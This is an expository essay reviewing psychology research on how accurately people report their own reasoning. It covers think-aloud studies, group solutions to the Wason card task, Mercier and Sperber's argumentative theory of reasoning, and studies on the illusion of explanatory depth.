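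Researchers can check people's reports of how they did arithmetic, because a problem like 17 × 45 can be solved in only a limited number of ways. They can also check reports in experiments where people learn a rule. In one, Verplanck and Oskamp asked people to sort illustrated cards into two piles and state the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put about 72% of cards in the right pile but gave a correct or nearly correct rule only 48% of the time. They seemed to be using knowledge they could not express.

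Dulany and O'Connell found a simpler explanation in 1963. With two piles, a person who is guessing will be right half the time. If she knows the answer for a proportion k of the cards and guesses the others, her rate of correct sorting is

k + (1 − k)/2

For this to equal 72%, k needs to be only about 44%, slightly less than the 48% of trials on which people stated a good rule. Dulany and O'Connell also compared each stated rule with what the person then did. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, people put the card where they had said they would.

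This agreement is excellent, but it shows only that people can accurately report which rule they are about to follow. They may still not know how they came up with the rule or why they tried that one first.

### Thinking aloud

If people can report what they are attending to, the best time to ask is while they are attending to it. In a think-aloud study, participants say whatever passes through their minds as they work. Ericsson and Simon predicted that this might slow people down but would not otherwise change what they did, because they would only be saying aloud thoughts they were having anyway. They expected that asking for explanations would change what people did, because a person who has to justify each step must think of things she would not otherwise have considered.

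Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested this with 24 students. Each student did four kinds of problem: one kind silently, one while thinking aloud, and two silently with a report right after each problem. The researchers rotated the conditions across students so that every kind of problem was done under every condition.

The students unscrambled anagrams such as GORRI ("rigor"), added three three-digit numbers in their heads, and completed visual patterns from an intelligence test. They also chose which of two gambles was worth more on average. For example, one gamble might offer a 32% chance of $6.90 and the other a 54% chance of $4.30. The first is worth 0.32 × $6.90, or about $2.21, and the second about $2.32, so a student had to multiply fairly carefully to pick the better one.

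According to Ericsson and Simon's theory, thinking aloud should have been harmless for the anagrams and gambles, since people handle letters and numbers in words anyway. It was more likely to interfere with the patterns, which people have to translate into words, and with the sums, which already fill short-term memory. Students who thought aloud got 20 percentage points more of the gambles right and 14 points fewer of the sums. Their accuracy on the anagrams and patterns did not change significantly. They also took 22% longer over each gamble and 44% longer over each anagram.

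The theory was wrong about the gambles, and the results for the patterns were better than it gave reason to expect. Russo and colleagues suggested that students may have worked harder on the gambles because they knew somebody would hear their mistakes. A student working alone might compare the two prizes roughly and move on, but would be embarrassed to do this aloud. If so, the recording would accurately describe a calculation that she would not have made in private. Each combination of task and condition had only six students, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

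The reports students gave afterwards also left out a great deal when the students could see only their answer. On the pattern problems, they made an average of 17.7 statements when thinking aloud but only 4.6 afterwards. On the addition problems, they left out 82% of the small early steps but only 30% of the later, more important ones.

Students who could see the original problem again gave longer reports on the sums than other students gave while thinking aloud, averaging 13.3 statements compared with 10.1. (The paper's text describes this as a decrease, but its averages show an increase.) A student looking at the numbers can easily work out what she must have done and report that as a memory. Russo and colleagues treated the extra statements as probable fabrications. They may have been too harsh, because a student struggling to add aloud may leave out steps she took. Nobody had a perfect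 record of the students' thinking to compare with either report.

A much larger review, *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* by Fox, Ericsson and Best, later supported Ericsson and Simon's main prediction. It combined 94 comparisons, with nearly 3,500 participants, between people who reported their thoughts as they worked and people who worked in silence. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −.03, indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts and actions, however, performed better than those who worked in silence. People tended to take longer on tasks when they gave reports of any kind.

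The 1989 result still stands, because an average near zero could mean either that thinking aloud rarely matters or that it helps with some tasks and harms others. The gains on gambles and losses on addition would largely offset each other in an average. Fox and colleagues accounted for whether a task was mainly visual, but that distinction would not separate gambles from addition, since both consist of numbers. Russo and colleagues' advice to check against a silent group still seems sensible for any new task.

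The review also doesn't establish whether what people said was true. If a chess player makes the same move whether or not she talks, talking hasn't changed her play, but she could still be leaving out whatever decided the move.

### When to expect an accurate report

People are more likely to be right about something they attended to at the time. A renter who compares two kitchens can report thinking about them, but she may not have noticed that she looked longer at the home on the right. Good evidence from arithmetic and rule learning supports this condition, but the home studies can't show how much it matters, because everyone received the same instruction to pay attention. Comparing people with and without that instruction would help to settle this.

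People also report their thinking more accurately when asked soon afterward, before other thoughts displace the ones in question. Participants in the home studies reported accurately even though they answered after 100 choices and at least twelve minutes. Ericsson and Simon were especially wary of questions that ask people to sum up a long series of trials, because such questions invite people to theorize. But they allowed that a person who follows one procedure throughout may remember it. Someone who chose by size 100 times was reminded of the procedure with each choice, but she would probably do much worse if asked why she had rejected the fourteenth home.

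The wording of the question also matters. A renter may remember what she was comparing, but she cannot remember how she would have chosen if the homes had been the other way round, because she never made that choice. Ericsson and Simon also put more trust in details that people volunteer than in a "yes" to a suggestion. Any renter can say yes when asked if she considered the traffic, but one who says unprompted that she rejected a home because it was next to a main road is more likely to be remembering.

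A particular person can still be wrong. Some participants in the home studies did worse than chance even though they had paid attention, had the attributes in front of them and answered questions about what they had considered. People who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than the rest, so a renter's rating of her own insight would not help us decide whether to believe her.

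## A card problem solved alone and in groups

Nobody argued with the renters when they told Morris and colleagues how much a kitchen had mattered to them. Outside the laboratory, people often give their reasons to someone who may disagree. Arguing helps a great deal with some problems, the best known of which is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s.

Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show E, K, 4 and 7. Somebody claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards would you have to turn over to find out whether this is true of all four? (It is worth choosing before you read on.)

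Only a card with a vowel and an odd number would make the claim false. The E might have an odd number on the back, so you need to turn it over. You can ignore the K, because the claim is only about cards with vowels. You can also ignore the 4, though it's tempting, because neither a vowel nor a consonant on its back would make the claim false. The 7 might have a vowel on its back, which would make the claim false, so the cards to turn over are the E and the 7.

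Most people choose the E alone, or the E and the 4. In 1975, Wason and Jonathan Evans found evidence that people are drawn to the cards the claim mentions and think of reasons afterwards. If the claim is changed to say that a card with a vowel does *not* have an even number, the right cards are the E and the 4, which people tend to choose anyway. They then explain, correctly, that these cards could prove the claim false. But the same people don't look for cards that could disprove the original claim, which would have led them to choose the 7. So when they explain their right answer well, they are probably describing how they chose no more accurately than when they explain their wrong answer badly.

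### Twenty groups of students

In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil reported giving the puzzle to 143 undergraduates. Thirty-two worked alone. The rest worked in 20 groups of five or six, and each group discussed the puzzle and agreed on an answer. In half the groups, members first tried it by themselves. Of the students who worked alone, 9% chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the groups (15 of 20).

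A group has more chances than one person of including somebody who can solve the puzzle, so some improvement is to be expected. Suppose each person working alone has a probability *p* of finding the answer. The probability that all *n* members of a group would fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one would succeed is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a member who has the answer always convinces the others, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins", the group's chance of success equals the chance that at least one member has the answer. With *p* = 0.09, that chance is 38% for a group of five and 43% for a group of six. At those rates, about 8 of the 20 groups should have succeeded, but 15 did.

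The groups may therefore have done more than spread an answer that one member already had. But only three of the 32 students working alone solved the problem, so the true solo rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 25%. At a solo rate of 20%, the formula gives 67% for groups of five and 74% for groups of six, close to the actual result. Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), put the usual solo rate between 10% and 20%.

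Even if the groups only spread the right answer, their success would be impressive. In a group of five, one student with the right answer would have had to persuade four who disagreed with her. If three members had needed to find the answer independently, fewer than 1 in 100 groups would have succeeded.

Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked European managers, psychologists who study reasoning, and people in the United States, India and Japan to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on the card puzzle. Every sample underestimated how much discussion would help. People did so even when the researchers had explained the answer to them, or when they had just solved the puzzle in a group themselves.

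### Arguments or confidence

A group might also adopt the right answer because the person who has it sounds sure of herself. Trouche and colleagues describe an earlier study of pairs solving easy math problems. The more confident partner was wrong in 12 pairs, and 7 of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Other researchers found that the only member with the right answer may say nothing if she is unsure of it.

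Trouche and colleagues gave 42 students in Paris three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. After answering each problem, students read another student's justification. To hide how confident the other student was, the justification was printed and contained no phrases such as "it's obvious". Students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases. Students with the right answer who read an argument for the wrong one did so in none of 35 cases.

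The researchers then gave 215 people this problem online. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people say that nobody can tell, because they aren't told whether Linda is married.

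Of the 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched to the right one after reading an argument for it, and 62 of these could then justify it properly. People who had been more confident in their wrong answer were no less likely to switch. None of the 19 people who had solved the problem changed their minds after reading an argument for the wrong answer.

To check whether people had switched because the argument sounded clever, the researchers changed the question so that "cannot be determined" was correct, then gave the same two arguments to another sample. Only one of the 26 people who had the right answer abandoned it, so people were apparently responding to whether the argument worked.

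More than half of those with the wrong answer kept it after reading a two-sentence proof that it was wrong, so these results don't show that people are good at judging arguments in general. Trouche and colleagues point out that someone reading a single printed argument can't get answers to their objections, as they could in a discussion.

They therefore gave the marriage problem to students in Switzerland, first alone and then in groups of three to five, and gave three arithmetic problems to French ten-year-olds in the same way. In one, a group of three birds takes 30 minutes to fly around a mountain, and the children had to say how long four birds would take (30 minutes). In another, Julie's favourite book is 33rd from the left and 44th from the right on a shelf, and the children had to work out how many books she has (76). The table gives results for these problems and one about a stamp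 collector. Some classes had another version of each problem.

| Problem | Groups in which someone had solved it alone | How many of these gave the right answer | Groups in which nobody had | How many of these gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage (students) | 11 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Birds (children) | 6 | 6 | 17 | 1 |
| Books (children) | 9 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| Stamps (children) | 13 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

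In all 11 groups where at least one student had found the answer to the marriage problem, those who had it convinced the rest. In five of these groups, only one student had found it, and in four of the 11, the most confident member did not have the right answer. On the bird and book problems, the children with the right answer were not the most confident in 12 cases, and the group got it right in 11 of them.

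These numbers are small, and the researchers left out a few groups. In one of those groups, a member had found the answer, but the group ended up objecting that Linda might be widowed or in a civil union, and so neither married nor unmarried in the usual sense. That objection seems reasonable, but the discussion also led the group away from the expected answer.

The marriage problem also shows that the formula can match a group success rate even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Since 22% of the students had solved the problem alone and the groups averaged about four people, the formula predicts that 63% of groups would succeed, and 14 of 22 (64%) did. But only 11 of the successful groups had a member who had already solved it. The other three worked out the answer together.

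Many students also seem to have understood the answer, not just accepted it. Afterwards each was given two similar problems. The answer to one was "yes" and the answer to the other was "cannot be determined", so repeating the group's answer would not have worked for both. Of the 55 students in successful groups, 31 got both right. The other 24 may only have followed the argument well enough to agree with it.

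Copying doesn't explain these results well either. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (2017), Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the unexpected answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

### The argumentative theory

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have proposed that reasoning works better in discussion because it evolved for discussion. Their argument starts by distinguishing reasoning, in which people weigh reasons for and against a conclusion, from intuitive inference, which covers all the other ways people draw conclusions. *Reasoning Serves Argumentation in Children* (Mercier, 2011) gives the example of a man called Peter who enters an underground station, sees people on the platform and assumes they are waiting for a train.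 He makes this inference intuitively, without considering any reasons for it. Then he notices a man in a security uniform and wonders whether the man is on duty. Peter is now reasoning, because he weighs the uniform, which suggests that the man is on duty, against the fact that he is sitting down and ignoring everyone.

Reasoning also depends on intuition. Someone explaining the card puzzle can point out that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but eventually her listener has to grasp this intuitively. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), argue that people can tell intuitively whether one thing is a good reason for another, and that reasoning is the deliberate use of this ability to find or judge reasons. In their view, people know what they have concluded, and may know an argument for it, but are never aware of the inference that led them there.

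Mercier and Sperber trace the need for this ability to a problem with communication. People learn a great deal from one another, but a speaker may be mistaken or lying. Listeners therefore benefit from what Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance, which involves considering how competent and well-meaning the speaker is and checking whether what she says fits with what they already believe. Vigilance protects listeners from false information but can also make them reject true information. A speaker with something useful to say therefore needs another way to convince listeners who do not trust her enough to take her word for it.

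A speaker can give listeners an argument that starts from something they already accept. In an example from Mercier's *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Sarah plans to take underground line A and Martin tells her to take line B. She may ignore him if that is all he says, but she will probably change her plans if he adds that line A wasn't working this morning. He gets his message across, and she avoids a wasted journey without having to trust his judgment about routes.

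Mercier and Sperber expected people to produce arguments differently from how they evaluate them. Someone who wants to convince others has little use for arguments against her own view, so she should mostly look for arguments in favour of it, a tendency called myside bias. She should also be lazy, giving the first argument she thinks will do. If Martin wants to rent a flat in Brooklyn because his commute would be shorter, Sarah could object in many ways, for example that her commute would be longer or would take her through rough areas. Martin saves effort by waiting to hear which objection she makes. Listeners, by contrast, should be demanding enough not to be misled by poor arguments, and objective enough to accept a good argument against their own view.

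If this is right, a group can reason well even though each member argues one-sidedly, because the others examine what each member says. Mercier and Sperber gave this explanation for the success of groups in an interview with ProSocial World (2018).

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and Sperber added self-justification as a second function. People care whether others think them sensible and trustworthy, so they offer reasons that make their beliefs and actions look right. Mercier and Sperber think people mainly use reasons to explain and justify conclusions they have already reached, whereas the common view is that reasons mainly guide people to their conclusions.

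### Whether an inaccurate reason is a malfunction

The theory offers an explanation for many of the false answers people give about themselves. In *Replies to Critics*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) write that the reasons participants gave in one of Mercier's experiments probably had no effect on their answers. They call this normal and think it is true of the reasons people produce in general.

The claim that this is normal depends on a series of steps, and the evidence supports some better than others. Experiments give good evidence that people argue one-sidedly and that groups solve certain problems far better than individuals. They also give evidence, though less of it, that people judge other people's arguments better than they produce their own. (The cleanest test would be to have people judge an argument of their own that they think is somebody else's.)

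The next step is to infer that this pattern suits a capacity for exchanging arguments better than one for correcting one's own mistakes in private. Mercier and Sperber compare this to the human foot, which people use to walk and run. Because its flat posture is better suited to walking, they infer that walking is its main function. Inferring function from structure is reasonable, but it depends on having considered the right alternatives.

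The claim that reasoning evolved because it helped our ancestors persuade and evaluate each other is conjecture. Mercier himself writes that such stories are "bound to remain speculative and incomplete". Experiments on students can make the claim more or less plausible, but they can't show what gave our ancestors an advantage.

If reasoning serves to persuade and justify, as conjectured, it can succeed even when people are wrong about why they believe something. A reason works for these purposes if listeners rightly find it good, whatever caused the speaker's belief. Suppose a student picks the E and the 7 because she likes vowels and odd numbers, then correctly explains why those cards test the claim. Her explanation is false as a report of how she chose, but it is a sound argument and her group should accept it.

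The theory doesn't imply that people's explanations of themselves are usually false, and the renters described their choices quite accurately. But a false explanation is still false, and learning that reasoning evolved for persuasion won't tell the raincoat buyer's friend why the buyer chose that coat.

The theory also seems to fit arguments about cards better than explanations of oneself. A listener can check the argument about the 7 without knowing anything about the speaker's mind, but he cannot check "I chose it for the seams" that way. If listeners use such explanations to predict someone's behaviour, they have reason to care whether the explanations are accurate, and they may stop trusting a speaker who keeps acting against her own explanations. Other researchers think that explaining oneself may serve to commit the speaker to acting consistently or to help her learn, so its effect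 on later behaviour would matter.

### Whether it pays to share one's beliefs

Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, asks what a speaker gains by making others believe what she already believes. Suppose she thinks she knows where to find food. If she convinces everyone else, they may help her gather it, or they may get there first and leave her with less. Myside bias helps her defend the beliefs she actually has, including false ones and ones she would do better to keep secret. This is different from being able to make people believe whatever suits her, which would be an obvious advantage. Dogramaci argues that spreading one's existing beliefs generally isn't beneficial, and that Mercier and Sperber have not shown that it is.

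Mercier and Sperber's 2019 replies appeared before this article, but their theory suggests a partial answer. A person can choose which of her beliefs to argue for. She can keep quiet about the food and speak up when she needs others to act with her, as Martin does when he and Sarah have to agree on a flat. In such cases she often wants others to share a belief because she is going to act on it herself.

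That explains why she would want to be persuasive, but not why she shouldn't first check whether she is right. If she persuades the group to go north and the food is in the south, she goes hungry too. Mercier and Sperber could reply that letting the listeners find the mistake takes less effort than checking first. That reply works only if the listeners have the relevant evidence and are willing to object, so Dogramaci's demand for a more general argument seems fair.

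Dogramaci also argues that the second function, which he describes as managing one's reputation, is not a plausible evolutionary function. This objection matters here because the theory's explanation of why people justify their own choices depends more on this function than on the first.

### Reasoning alone

A more traditional view is that reasoning helps individuals correct their intuitions and make better decisions. Mercier and Sperber object that people often use it to defend their intuitions instead, as most do with the bat-and-ball problem. But researchers chose that problem and the card puzzle because their wrong answers are tempting, so low scores on them don't show that reasoning on one's own is generally ineffective. People also benefit from reasoning on their own when they multiply 17 by 45 in their heads or realise they have double-booked an afternoon.

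Groups succeed partly because some people reason well alone. "Truth wins" requires somebody to find the truth, and 19 of the 87 Swiss students in the analysis had solved the marriage problem before they spoke to anyone. If people could only defend their first intuition, a group might do no better than its members would alone, unless one of them happened to have the right intuition.

Mercier and Sperber accept that solitary reasoning is sometimes useful and that a trait can have several functions. They doubt that these occasional benefits explain why people evolved such a demanding ability, or why it is so one-sided. This is a good reply to the view that reasoning is mainly for correcting oneself, but it doesn't show that private benefits played only a small part in its evolution. Settling that would require knowing how often people in the past solved problems alone and how much this helped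 them.

Mascarenhas (2019) agrees with much of Mercier and Sperber's case but thinks they criticize too many theories, because many psychologists of reasoning were trying to explain quick, intuitive inferences, such as the impulse to choose the E and the 4, rather than deliberate reasoning. Mercier and Sperber replied that they were disputing a narrower claim, made by some leading psychologists, that deliberate reasoning exists mainly to correct intuitions and improve individual decisions.

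Mercier and Sperber also specified results that would count against their theory. Evidence that people are deeply biased against good arguments that challenge their views would contradict one of their main claims. If myside bias occurred throughout the mind, and not only in reasoning, it would no longer be a sign that reasoning evolved for argument. Some psychologists already think the bias is that widespread, though Mercier and Sperber disagree.

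### Reasons as a way to act together

The philosopher Andy Norman has proposed that reasoning evolved to help people align their intentions. For example, hunters who want different things need to settle on a plan, and giving reasons is one way to do it. Prochownik (2019) similarly suggests that sharing reasons might help people choose allies, recognise members of their own group, agree on common goals and motivate each other to act.

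Mercier and Sperber replied that people can do these things with or without reasons. A person can show which side she is on by stating an opinion or wearing a religious symbol. The ability to signal allegiance therefore doesn't explain why people can produce and assess reasons in particular.

The reply works well for signalling and raising morale, but less well for agreeing on goals. Two people who want to hunt in different places can't settle where to go by wearing badges, and may have to compare reasons. Mercier and Sperber could count this as argument, since each is trying to convince the other. Their theory and Norman's may then differ mostly in whether the benefit is better information or better cooperation. Mercier's example of choosing a flat involves both.

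Prochownik also suggested that people judge reasons differently depending on who gives them. Mercier and Sperber expect a speaker's status to affect how hard a listener tries to understand an argument, but not how good it seems once she has understood it. They compare this to a mathematical proof, which is equally convincing from a scoundrel. In a preliminary test, Mercier and two colleagues attributed equally strong arguments to sources that people either highly trusted or highly distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect people's evaluations. An employee may still agree publicly with her boss's terrible argument without being convinced by it.

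### When discussion fails

Children who had solved the stamp problem convinced their groups less often than those who had solved the other two. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. He pays €140 and receives €160, so he makes €20. Many people think he makes €10, because they count selling the stamp for €70 and buying it back for €80 as a loss of €10. Five of the 13 groups that included a child with the right answer got the problem wrong, and the most confident child often prevailed.

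Trouche and colleagues suggest that a child who adds up the payments correctly may still be unable to say what is wrong with the other calculation. Similarly, Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi found that people who had answered a version about a horse wrongly stuck to their answer when they saw the correct solution, unless the explanation dealt with the source of their mistake.

Mercier and Sperber replied that this was not a group discussion, and that people who make the mistake have already done the correct calculation and then subtracted the supposed loss, so it isn't surprising that repeating the calculation doesn't help. This is plausible, but one could excuse almost any failure by saying afterwards that nobody explained the right answer well enough. They acknowledge part of this problem by accepting that their theory would be in trouble if such failures were more common than successes.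 Researchers could test the explanation by identifying in advance which group members can say why the tempting answer is wrong, and then checking whether those members persuade the others.

Most of the experiments also use problems with an answer that people can demonstrate to each other. On questions of perception or general knowledge, researchers can predict a group's answer fairly well by giving more weight to its more confident members. In one study, 13-year-olds did worse on a physics problem after discussing it, perhaps because they lacked the concept they needed and the better arguments available to them favoured the wrong answer. Many disagreements about politics, or about which job to take, resemble these cases more than they resemble the card puzzle.

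People can dispute someone's explanation of her own choice without being able to show what caused it. If a shopper says she chose the last pair of stockings for its quality, her friends can point out that all four pairs are identical. They can't show her that its position made the difference, because that would take a record of many shoppers' choices. They may well share her theory of what makes people buy stockings, in which case they have no reason to object.

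Discussion also tends to fail when nobody disagrees. According to Mercier, members of a like-minded group keep adding arguments for the view they share but seldom examine them, and they may become more extreme. *Reasoning and Argumentation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, says discussion seems to improve performance when members have common incentives but disagree about something. Moshman acknowledges in a later chapter that groups are sometimes less rational than their members, and that much depends on a group's size and circumstances.

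A group can share a goal and still disagree enough to benefit from argument. Mercier and Sperber give the example of twelve British Quakers who campaigned against slavery. The Quakers decided to work for an end to the British slave trade, though they might have talked each other into demanding immediate freedom for all slaves, which had little chance of success at the time. Mercier and Sperber suggest the Quakers avoided that demand because they agreed about the goal but not about how to reach it.

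## Judging one's own argument as if it were someone else's

Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts that people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. This is hard to check by listening to a discussion, because the arguments people hear differ from the ones they give. A man who is happy with his own argument and rejects his sister's may do so because hers is worse.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had people judge one of their own arguments while believing it was someone else's. They adapted the covert swap that two of them, Johansson and Hall, had used with photographs of faces.

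### The swapped argument

The researchers gave five short logic problems to 237 Americans online. A problem of this kind might say that a library owns atlases, among other things, and that no atlas can be taken out of the building, then ask what follows about the library's books. Since atlases are books, it follows that some of the books can't be taken out. Someone in a hurry might answer that none of them can, which doesn't follow, because the library might lend its novels. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote down why they chose it.

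Straight afterwards, the participants saw all five problems again. For each one, the researchers reminded them of their answer, showed them a different answer and an argument for it, supposedly from another participant, and let them change their minds. On four of the problems, the reminder was true and the researchers had written the argument. On the other, the reminder was false. A participant who had answered that no books may leave would read that she had chosen "some may not", and would see her own answer and argument attributed to someone else. Participants who had answered this problem correctly read that they had given the most common wrong answer.

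At the end, the researchers described the trick and asked whether people had noticed it. Just over half said yes, but only 32% of these could say which problem it was, and guessing among the five would succeed 20% of the time. The researchers excluded everyone who said yes. This probably removed many people who had noticed nothing, but it made it likely that the rest had mistaken their own argument for someone else's.

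A second experiment, with 174 new participants, gave very similar results.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had noticed the swap | 53% | 46% |
| Of the others, rejected their own argument | 56% (60 of 108) | 58% (50 of 86) |
| Rejected it when their answer had been wrong | 66% (42 of 64) | 69% (34 of 49) |
| Rejected it when their answer had been right | 41% (18 of 44) | 43% (16 of 37) |

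So more than half of these people rejected reasons they had thought good enough to write a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject their reasons when their answer was wrong, and the share with the right answer rose by about 20 percentage points in both experiments.

Participants still accepted a third of their own arguments for wrong answers across the two experiments, and rejected 42% of their arguments for right ones. Some of those rejections may have been justified, because the researchers sorted arguments by whether the answer was right, and people can give a bad argument for a right answer.

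### What the swap changed

The participant judged her own words, so a difference in the quality of the arguments can't explain why she was stricter. But the swap made her believe both that someone else had written the argument and that she had given the opposite answer. Either belief could have made her more critical.

Disagreeing with an argument may affect how carefully people examine it more than thinking it is someone else's does. Jonathan Evans and two colleagues found in 1983 that people examine an argument less carefully when they agree with its conclusion, and in the preliminary test that Mercier and Sperber describe, trusting the source made no apparent difference. Researchers could separate the two effects by telling a participant that her own argument came from someone who agreed with her.

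People might also do better because they look at a problem again. Trouche and colleagues designed their second experiment partly to check this. Participants gave a fast, intuitive answer, then saw the problem again, wrote an argument for their answer and could change it. This second look while defending an answer didn't help. Only 23 of 164 people changed their answer to the problem that the researchers would later swap, and people who had been right were about as likely to change (13%) as people who had been wrong (17%, though the paper's discussion gives 5%).

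On the later look, however, participants also saw a rival answer next to the one that was supposedly theirs. Someone who had said that no books may leave might see "some may not" and realise at once that it was right, without finding any fault in her old argument. To measure how much the false label contributed, the experiments would have needed a comparison group who saw the same two answers and the same argument, all correctly labelled.

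A later study by the same team gives another reason for caution about the 56%. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them another person's estimate and let them revise their own. The researchers measured how far people moved:

weight given to the other estimate = |final − own| / |other − own|

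If someone said 70, saw another person's estimate of 80 and settled on 72, the weight given to the other estimate was 2/10, or 0.2. People typically gave it a weight of about 0.2. On some questions the researchers again switched the labels, so that the participant's own estimate was presented as the other person's and vice versa. Among people who didn't notice, the average weight given to the estimate labelled as the other person's rose somewhat, to between 0.22 and 0.39 in four experiments, but it always stayed below 0.5. People leaned towards whichever number they thought was theirs, even though nobody had given them an argument for either, and even when told to answer as quickly as possible.

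In the logic experiments, a person who "rejected" her own argument also kept the answer labelled as hers. Some people probably kept it out of habit, without finding anything wrong with the argument, so the overall rejection rate is poor evidence that they read critically. The difference of about 25 points between the rejection rates for wrong and right answers is better evidence, since that habit would apply to both.

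That difference comes from a selected group. In the first experiment, 64% of the people who had solved the swapped problem said they noticed the trick, compared with 41% of those who had not, so the analysis excluded most of the people who had been right. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, an article on the study, suggests that some of those who remained may not have been paying much attention to the problems or their own answers. No other laboratory seems to have published a replication.

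The logic problems also had right answers, so the researchers could tell whether people who rejected their own arguments were showing good judgment or just being stubborn. They couldn't have told the difference if the arguments had been about whether to move to Brooklyn.

### Explaining how a zip works

Logic problems contain nearly everything one needs to check an argument about them. Checking an explanation of how something works usually requires outside knowledge, and people are often wrong about whether they understand the subject well enough to judge.

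Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated the problem in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they first used examples to teach participants what counted as shallow, partial and deep understanding on a 7-point scale. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and rated their understanding again. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards, and finally read an expert's explanation.

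People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as the names of capitals, so a general tendency to overrate one's knowledge doesn't fully explain it. Later researchers found the illusion in experts and in children. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, tested children from kindergarten to fourth grade.

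Sloman (2022) found that trying to explain how a political policy works also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood it, but only for issues that people judge by consequences, not for those involving values they refuse to trade off. According to Crawford (2021), an earlier study found that people took less extreme positions after explaining how a policy would work, but not after giving reasons for their position. Researchers dispute that effect on opinions.

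It is less clear why the ratings fall. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found in three preregistered studies that people who had tried to explain one thing also lowered their ratings of how well they understood others. After trying to explain a zip, for example, they gave lower ratings to their knowledge of how snow forms. The usual explanation is that people discover gaps in their knowledge of a thing when they try to explain it, but trying to explain a zip would be unlikely to reveal gaps in their knowledge of snow. They may have become more modest in general, or begun to use the scale more strictly.

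People may also misunderstand what the experimenter wants them to rate. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio waves carry music. Similarly, a person who gives herself a 6 for zips may mean that she can use them perfectly well, and her rating would then be accurate for the question she thought she was answering.

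The drop in ratings therefore doesn't measure exactly how much people overestimated themselves. Testing what they know is more direct. In the international survey reported in *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, over 70% of people said they could explain climate change, but only about 41% picked both the definition and the explanation that scientists most widely accept, from three options each. The gap was smaller for healthy nutrition, which over 70% said they could explain and at least 63% answered correctly.

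Hearing an explanation can create the same false confidence. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* says that learners usually overestimate what they have learned, and suggests that people who understand what they see happening assume they also understand the mechanism behind it. Listeners who think they have followed every step have no reason to ask about a step the explanation left out.

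### Irrelevant neuroscience

Suppose someone says that people remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle because they are worse at remembering the items in between. This explanation is circular, since it only repeats what it was meant to explain. Now suppose the speaker adds that brain scans show activity in areas involved in memory. Those areas would be active when people remember any part of the list, so this doesn't help explain why the middle is harder to remember.

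Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, asked people to rate good and circular explanations of psychological findings, after adding irrelevant neuroscience to half of each kind. People without advanced training in the subject found an explanation more satisfying when it contained the neuroscience, especially when the explanation was bad. They still rated good explanations above bad ones.

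Circular explanations may be especially easy to disguise. *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* notes that the conclusion of a circular argument follows from its premise, because the two are the same claim in different words. A listener who checks only whether the conclusion follows will find nothing wrong.

Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor report in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* that researchers have since replicated the 2008 finding several times. But the effect doesn't appear in every setting. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) gave undergraduates an exercise meant to make them aware of the effect. Unlike participants in earlier studies, these students gave their highest ratings to good explanations without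 neuroscience.

People often confuse this finding with a different one, that brain pictures make a claim more persuasive. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, point out that Weisberg and colleagues used only text. The claim about pictures has replicated much less well. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several other studies that failed to replicate it.

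Other things besides neuroscience make an explanation feel better than it is. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people prefer longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that only name the phenomenon.

### When people judge explanations well

In these experiments, people judged arguments best when they could check them and had a reason to, as with the problem about Paul, Linda and Patrick. In the study of the swapped arguments, people had the whole problem in front of them and believed they disagreed with the author. They were more critical than they had been when writing their own arguments, but they still made many mistakes.

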